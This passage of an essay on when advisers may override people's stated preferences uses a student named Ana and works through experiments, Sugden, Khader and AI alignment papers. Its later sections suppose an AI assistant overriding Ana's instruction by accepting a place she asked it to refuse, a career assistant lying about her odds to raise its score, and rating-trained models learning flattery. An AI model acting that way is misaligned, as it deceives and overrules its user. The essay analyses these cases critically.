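| Leaves her alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Enrols her regardless | +30 | −5 | 16 |
| Tells her the odds | +30 | 0 | 18 |

Telling her the odds does better than enrolling her, and it doesn't override her preference. The extra 2 points come from the chance that she already knows the odds and would stay where she is. Changing the 60% wouldn't make enrolling her the better choice, as long as she believes the adviser and acts on what she hears.

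But Ana might not believe the adviser. The gain from telling people in her position is proportional to the share who believe the figure, and if more than about one in nine ignored it, enrolling everybody would be better. So an adviser who thinks Ana is too stubborn to listen could still use this calculation to justify enrolling her.

The average gain of 16 points is probably an overestimate, though. It depends on Ana being just as likely to qualify if someone forced her onto the course. If her chance fell from 70% to 50% because she resented being there, the average gain would be zero. The calculation also gives no weight to being overruled, which people tend to mind even when the result suits them.

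An adviser who compared only enrolling Ana and leaving her alone would favor enrolling her whenever the chance that she holds a false belief is above one in seven, because she has 30 points to gain and only 5 to lose. The adviser could overrule her even while thinking she very probably knew her own mind. Anyone who proposes to override a choice should therefore say what would happen if they just gave the person the information.

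### Permission in advance

Ana could also authorise the adviser to act for her. If she values qualifying at 100, she might say "apply for me if my chance is better than 40%", because above that chance, training is worth more to her than her job. If she values it at 50, she would say 80%. The adviser, who knows that her chance is 70%, would apply in the first case but not in the second. Ana would do as well as if the adviser had told her the odds.

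The Bonn experiment by Herweg and colleagues, described earlier, also shows how willing people are to hand over their choices to "choice assistants". Each assistant applied one rule of consistent choice without adding any preferences. The transitivity assistant, for example, took two choices a student had already made and worked out which third choice would be consistent with them.

In the main group, people let an assistant choose for them in 61% of cases. The 112 students who saw the plainer layout were much keener on some assistants than others.

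| What the assistant does | Share who let it choose |
|---|---|
| Picks a gamble that is at least as good at every level of winnings | 77% |
| Avoids preferences that go round in a circle | 74% |
| Treats gambles with the same chances and prizes alike | 59% |
| Ignores outcomes that both gambles share | 46% |

Many people will therefore accept help with being consistent, but someone who imposed all four rules on everybody would overrule a lot of people, and most people in the case of the last rule.

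Some students also took their permission back. In the second group, there were 95 cases where a student had accepted an assistant and then made choices that broke its rule. When students saw the conflict, they mostly left it alone, but they dismissed the assistant in 36% of these cases and changed their choices to fit the rule in 11%. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants, by contrast, changed their choices more often than they dropped the rule. Both experiments let people change their minds after seeing what the rule would do in a particular case, and anyone who relies on people's advance permission should let them do so too.

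The results don't support enrolling Ana against her will. The students agreed to let the assistant choose, the stakes were small, and the assistant worked only from their own answers. An adviser who replaced Ana's 50 with 100 would no longer be working out what followed from her answer.

### When information changes nothing

Suppose the adviser tells Ana the odds and she says she already knew them. This is the case where her value for qualifying fell from 100 to 50 while the course was out of reach. Training is worth 35 by her present valuation and 70 by her old one, while her job is worth 40.

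More facts about the course won't settle this. The adviser could compromise by giving some weight to each valuation, but giving the old one just 15% would be enough to favour training. In choosing that weight, the adviser would be deciding for Ana how much her old valuation should count. The 60% given to the false-belief reading in the earlier calculation was different because it was an estimate the adviser could check by asking Ana what she thought her chances were.

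Thaler and Sunstein say that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves". A nudge steers people without forbidding any option or making it expensive. For example, the college could enrol Ana unless she cancels. Their standard works well when a person would make the same judgement whenever we asked, as with someone who wants to save for retirement but never gets round to filling in the form. It is also clear how to apply it if Ana has a false belief, since she would favour training once she knew the truth.

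In the harder case, the standard leaves open which of Ana's judgments to use. When deciding, she would say that enrolling makes her worse off. After a year on the course, she might value qualifying at 100 again and be glad that the college enrolled her. But if it hadn't, she might be equally glad to have stayed in her job. A nudge is easy to refuse, so it would interfere with her choice less than forcing her would. That is a reason to think nudging her is permissible, but not that nursing would be good for her.

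### Keeping the place open

According to *Preferences versus opportunities* (Fumagalli 2022), Robert Sugden thinks economists should judge policies by the range of options they give people, whether or not people choose consistently. He would rather do this than decide between the stated and the corrected preference. He thinks it is in people's interest to be able to satisfy any preference they might come to have, and he treats a person as responsible for all her actions, past, present and future. On this view, if Ana refuses this year and applies next year, she doesn't have to explain which decision was really hers.

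This suggests that the college should hold her place for a year. She can use it if she comes to value qualifying at 100 and ignore it if she doesn't. The college can therefore help her without knowing which valuation is right, which is a large advantage in a case like this, where information doesn't help.

Fumagalli replies that opportunities are hard to measure. Sugden compares two sets of options only when one contains everything in the other plus something more that a person might want. Holding Ana's place passes this test if it takes nothing away from her. But suppose the college can afford to hold places for a year or to run an evening course, but not both. Sugden's rule can't rank these policies because neither offers everything the other does. Most real budgets force choices of this kind.

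Counting the options doesn't solve the problem. Ten nursing courses that start on different days of the same week give Ana more options than one nursing course and one accountancy course, but most people would say the pair gives her a better choice. To explain why, we have to say how much the options differ in ways that matter to people, which is hard to do without asking what people prefer. Sugden, however, wanted to define opportunities without relying on preferences. What one person can do also depends on what others choose. If every applicant deferred, there might not be room for them all next year.

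If Ana wrongly thinks her chance is 20%, she is free to take the course but doesn't see that it is worth taking. Holding the place open won't help her much, and telling her the odds doesn't obviously add to her options. Her case illustrates Fumagalli's point that measures of people's opportunities can differ from measures of the opportunities they think they have. Someone who cares about opportunity could reasonably want her to have the information as well, but would have to explain why it makes her better off if her options stay the same.

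A defender of Sugden can reply that policymakers should accept that opportunity can't be measured. Accepting this is easier for Ana's adviser, who can often find her another option without taking one away, than for a ministry that has to choose between two programmes. Fumagalli doesn't claim that preferences are easy to measure, only that opportunities don't give economists a more reliable basis than preferences do.

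### Changing the options instead of overruling the person

Ana's loss of interest in nursing is fairly mild. People who have lived with poverty or discrimination may have given up on much more, and it can seem callous to leave their choices alone.

Some feminist philosophers argue that people living under oppression aren't fully autonomous, however carefully they have thought about their lives. Natalie Stoljar, for instance, holds that an autonomous person must be able to defy oppressive expectations without losing anything by it. Khader (2020), in *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy*, objects that respect for autonomy is one of the main reasons for not overruling people, and that this view perversely removes that protection from those whom others are already most inclined to overrule.

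Khader worries that hard paternalism, which places heavy burdens on what a person has chosen, can easily make oppressed people worse off. Her objection doesn't assume that we should always leave people alone. She agrees with the feminist complaint that overvaluing non-interference often protects men and harms women.

People who comply with an unfair practice often get something they need from it, so ending the practice can harm them. Khader cites Uma Narayan's example of women who wear veils partly because they depend on income from a shrine, which attracts visitors partly because the women look pure. Closing the shrine might weaken the practice, but the women would lose their income and might not soon find another.

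A policy that reduces one kind of oppression can make another worse. In Khader's example, restrictions on beauty practices might free some women from pressure about their looks. But others often treat disabled women as if they had no sexuality, and these women would lose a way to challenge that attitude. People might also take the restrictions as a sign that women are too foolish to decide such things for themselves.

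Overruling people also discards information. People who live under a bad arrangement usually know the most about how a change would affect them, and their resistance may be the first sign that the change is badly designed. They are also less likely to support reforms that burden them heavily.

Not every feminist philosopher agrees. Khader notes, for example, that Clare Chambers supports a ban on breast implants. One advantage of a ban over persuasion is that it can change everyone's expectations at the same time. If one woman refuses to meet a beauty standard that others still meet, she alone suffers the consequences. This is a good reason to consider collective rules, but it doesn't show that outsiders should write them. The women affected might want such a rule themselves, which we could learn by asking them.

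Khader's reasons mostly concern what tends to happen when outsiders intervene, so they are stronger in some cases than in others and support only a presumption against overriding people. They apply quite well to Ana. If she lost interest in nursing partly because her father kept telling her she wasn't clever enough, an adviser who enrolled her against her will would also be telling her that she can't judge her own life. The adviser could instead change her options by finding her a grant, asking the college to hold her place, or introducing her to someone who qualified at her age. If she still says 50, the adviser has more reason to believe her, because she has refused a better offer than the one she first turned down.

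### What an AI assistant should follow

People who build AI systems face the same questions, and most have started from preferences. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers on making AI systems follow human values and found that 82% treated preferences as a stand-in for values and 79% did not define values. These figures may overstate how common both practices are, because the researchers looked for papers that cited four well-known works, most of them about training AI on human feedback. Two readers also agreed only about three-quarters of the time on whether a paper defined values. Still, a system that treats preferences as values can't represent the possibility that Ana's refusal conflicts with what she cares about.

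Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes six things that an AI system could follow. To see how they differ, suppose that Ana asks an AI assistant to turn down her place, and that the assistant knows her chance of qualifying is 70%. (The middle column is invented.)

| What the assistant follows | What it might do | A worry that Gabriel raises |
|---|---|---|
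| Her instructions | Send exactly the words she dictated | People can get what they ask for and not what they want, like King Midas |
| Her intentions | Send a refusal that says what she meant | She may be misinformed |
| Her revealed preferences | Conclude that she dislikes nursing and stop showing her courses | Her choices may reflect ignorance or adaptation |
| Her informed preferences | Accept the place, because she would want it if she knew the odds | Somebody has to choose how to correct her, and informed people can still want to do harm |
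| Her interests | Recommend whatever is best for her health, security and relationships | What is good for her may be unfair to others |
| Values | Do what it morally ought to do, by her standards or society's | People disagree about which values, and about who should choose them |

The fourth row shows why it matters who may act. An assistant that accepted the place might be right about what an informed Ana would want, but she asked it to refuse. It could have told her the figure and waited for her answer.

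Gabriel favours following values, partly because moral principles can combine the other five options. For example, a principle might let people direct the assistant as they like unless they would harm someone else, and require it to mention facts they seem to have missed. Ana would then hear the figure and decide which letter to send. Gabriel thinks designers need fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection, but don't need to discover the true morality first.

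Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, propose asking what a good assistant would do. A good assistant admits that it may not know what someone wants, and doesn't assume that her choices in one part of life reveal what she wants in another. It pays attention to the values behind her requests. When her options are difficult to compare, it helps her understand them but doesn't pretend to know which is best. It also considers other people, so it may try to talk an angry person out of hurting someone, and may refuse to help them do it.

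They accept that following informed preferences would correct many errors, but think it fails when someone's values change for reasons other than learning or reasoning. In that case, neither the old nor the new preferences are better informed. This is Ana's situation if her 50 is an adaptation. Under their standard, a good assistant can explain the options and leave the decision to her, without deciding whether 50 or 100 is correct. That seems right for a system whose job is to assist, though it wouldn't help a government decide how many nursing places to fund.

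Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that developers already follow standards of this kind more than they admit. When companies pay people to compare a chatbot's answers, they often ask which answer is more helpful or truthful rather than which one the rater would personally like to receive, so the ratings are evidence about a standard. The researchers don't object to learning preferences for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people usually know how to weigh price against quality.

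They say that a good assistant should let people's values change in acceptable ways and avoid manipulating them, but they leave open the hard question of which changes are acceptable. They think everyone affected should negotiate the standards. A company that wrote the rules alone would still be deciding how its users may change, even if it called the result good assistance.

### Aspirations and flawed feedback

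Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, doubt that negotiation is safe, because people with bad values could agree on bad rules. They want developers to set a minimum standard that no local preference can override. An AI system should aim for competence, judged by results rather than approval, and pursue it only by accurate, honest and lawful means. Above that minimum, it can adapt to different people and cultures.

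Kazeev and Phan argue that stated preferences are closer than ratings to what people aspire to. People say they want accurate and honest AI systems, but their ratings of individual answers can train a system to flatter them. Kazeev and Phan seem right on this point, which gives developers a good reason not to treat every rating as a correction of what people said they wanted.

However, Kazeev and Phan defend their standard in two ways that can conflict. They say that it expresses people's aspirations, but also that accuracy is judged against reality and competence by results, whatever a population prefers. If people thought carefully and decided that they would rather have some comforting falsehoods, only the second defence would support the standard, and Kazeev and Phan would presumably keep it. It may still be a good standard, but developers who adopt it should say that they are limiting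 what people can have, not just giving them what they really want.

Kazeev and Phan acknowledge that judging by results also creates an opening for paternalism. Patients may take their medicine more reliably if a doctor exaggerates how well it works, and a system that learned only from results would learn to lie to people for their own good. Suppose that Ana values qualifying at 50, and that a career assistant gets credit for every user who qualifies. If it told her that her chance was 90%, training would look worth 45, more than her present job, and she would enrol. At her true chance, training is worth only 35, less than her present job. The lie would improve the assistant's score but leave her worse off by her own valuation.

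Kazeev and Phan therefore treat honesty as a fixed limit that good results can't override. The assistant may not tell Ana 90% even if she would thank it later. This is a sensible rule for an assistant that talks to millions of people, because few of them could check whether a particular lie was kind. But they still allow the assistant to choose its framing and emphasis, as an honest doctor would, and that can be enough to reverse a choice, as the disease problem showed.

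Their standard also doesn't determine how much nursing should be worth to Ana. They accept that the user's goal determines which results count, and that people can reasonably disagree about many goals. So the standard would stop the assistant from misleading her about her odds, but it gives the assistant no basis for choosing between 50 and 100.

The choice between the stated and the corrected preference is most controversial where bad institutions have shaped what people do. In a survey that Kazeev and Phan cite, about nine in ten people in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt said that getting a job through personal connections was common. Kazeev and Phan call using connections a rational adaptation, and argue that an AI system that helps people do it would strengthen the practice. That is plausible, but Khader's point about veiled women applies here too, because someone who refuses to use connections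 while everyone else does may not get the job. Even if an assistant's refusal to help is right for society, the person who loses out is the user, who may be poor. An assistant that refuses should tell her that it is doing so out of fairness to others, and not claim to be serving her real wishes.

### What developers have written down

OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which announced an earlier version of the company's rules for its models, says that they should "empower users to make their own best decisions". They should avoid "steering users with an agenda", but also work out the user's goals and give critical feedback when appropriate. The company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* lists respect for user freedom among the things the rules cover. These aims seem to support telling Ana the odds and then writing the letter she asks for. They offer less help if she already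 knows the odds and has lost interest in nursing, because questioning her 50 could count as either critical feedback or steering.

Joe Carlsmith, who doubted that idealised versions of people have authority over the real ones, wrote parts of Anthropic's rules. *Claude's constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith) describes a chance to help AI models "embody the best in humanity". That sounds closer to Kazeev and Phan's aspirations than to following whatever users choose, but the phrase is too broad to settle when a model should defer to someone.

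Writing rules for a model also doesn't guarantee that it will follow them. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* says that the constitution directly shapes training, but that the model's outputs "might not always adhere" to it. Training on users' ratings could make the model less likely to follow it.

Ana's case would make a reasonable test. A developer could have a model talk to many simulated users who want to turn down a course, telling the model each time that the user's true chance is 70%. Half the users would think their chance was 20%, and the other half would know the odds and say they had lost interest. A good assistant should tell the first group the true odds and then accept whatever they decide. It might ask the second group once what had changed, but it should then write the refusal without making up better odds or raising the subject again.
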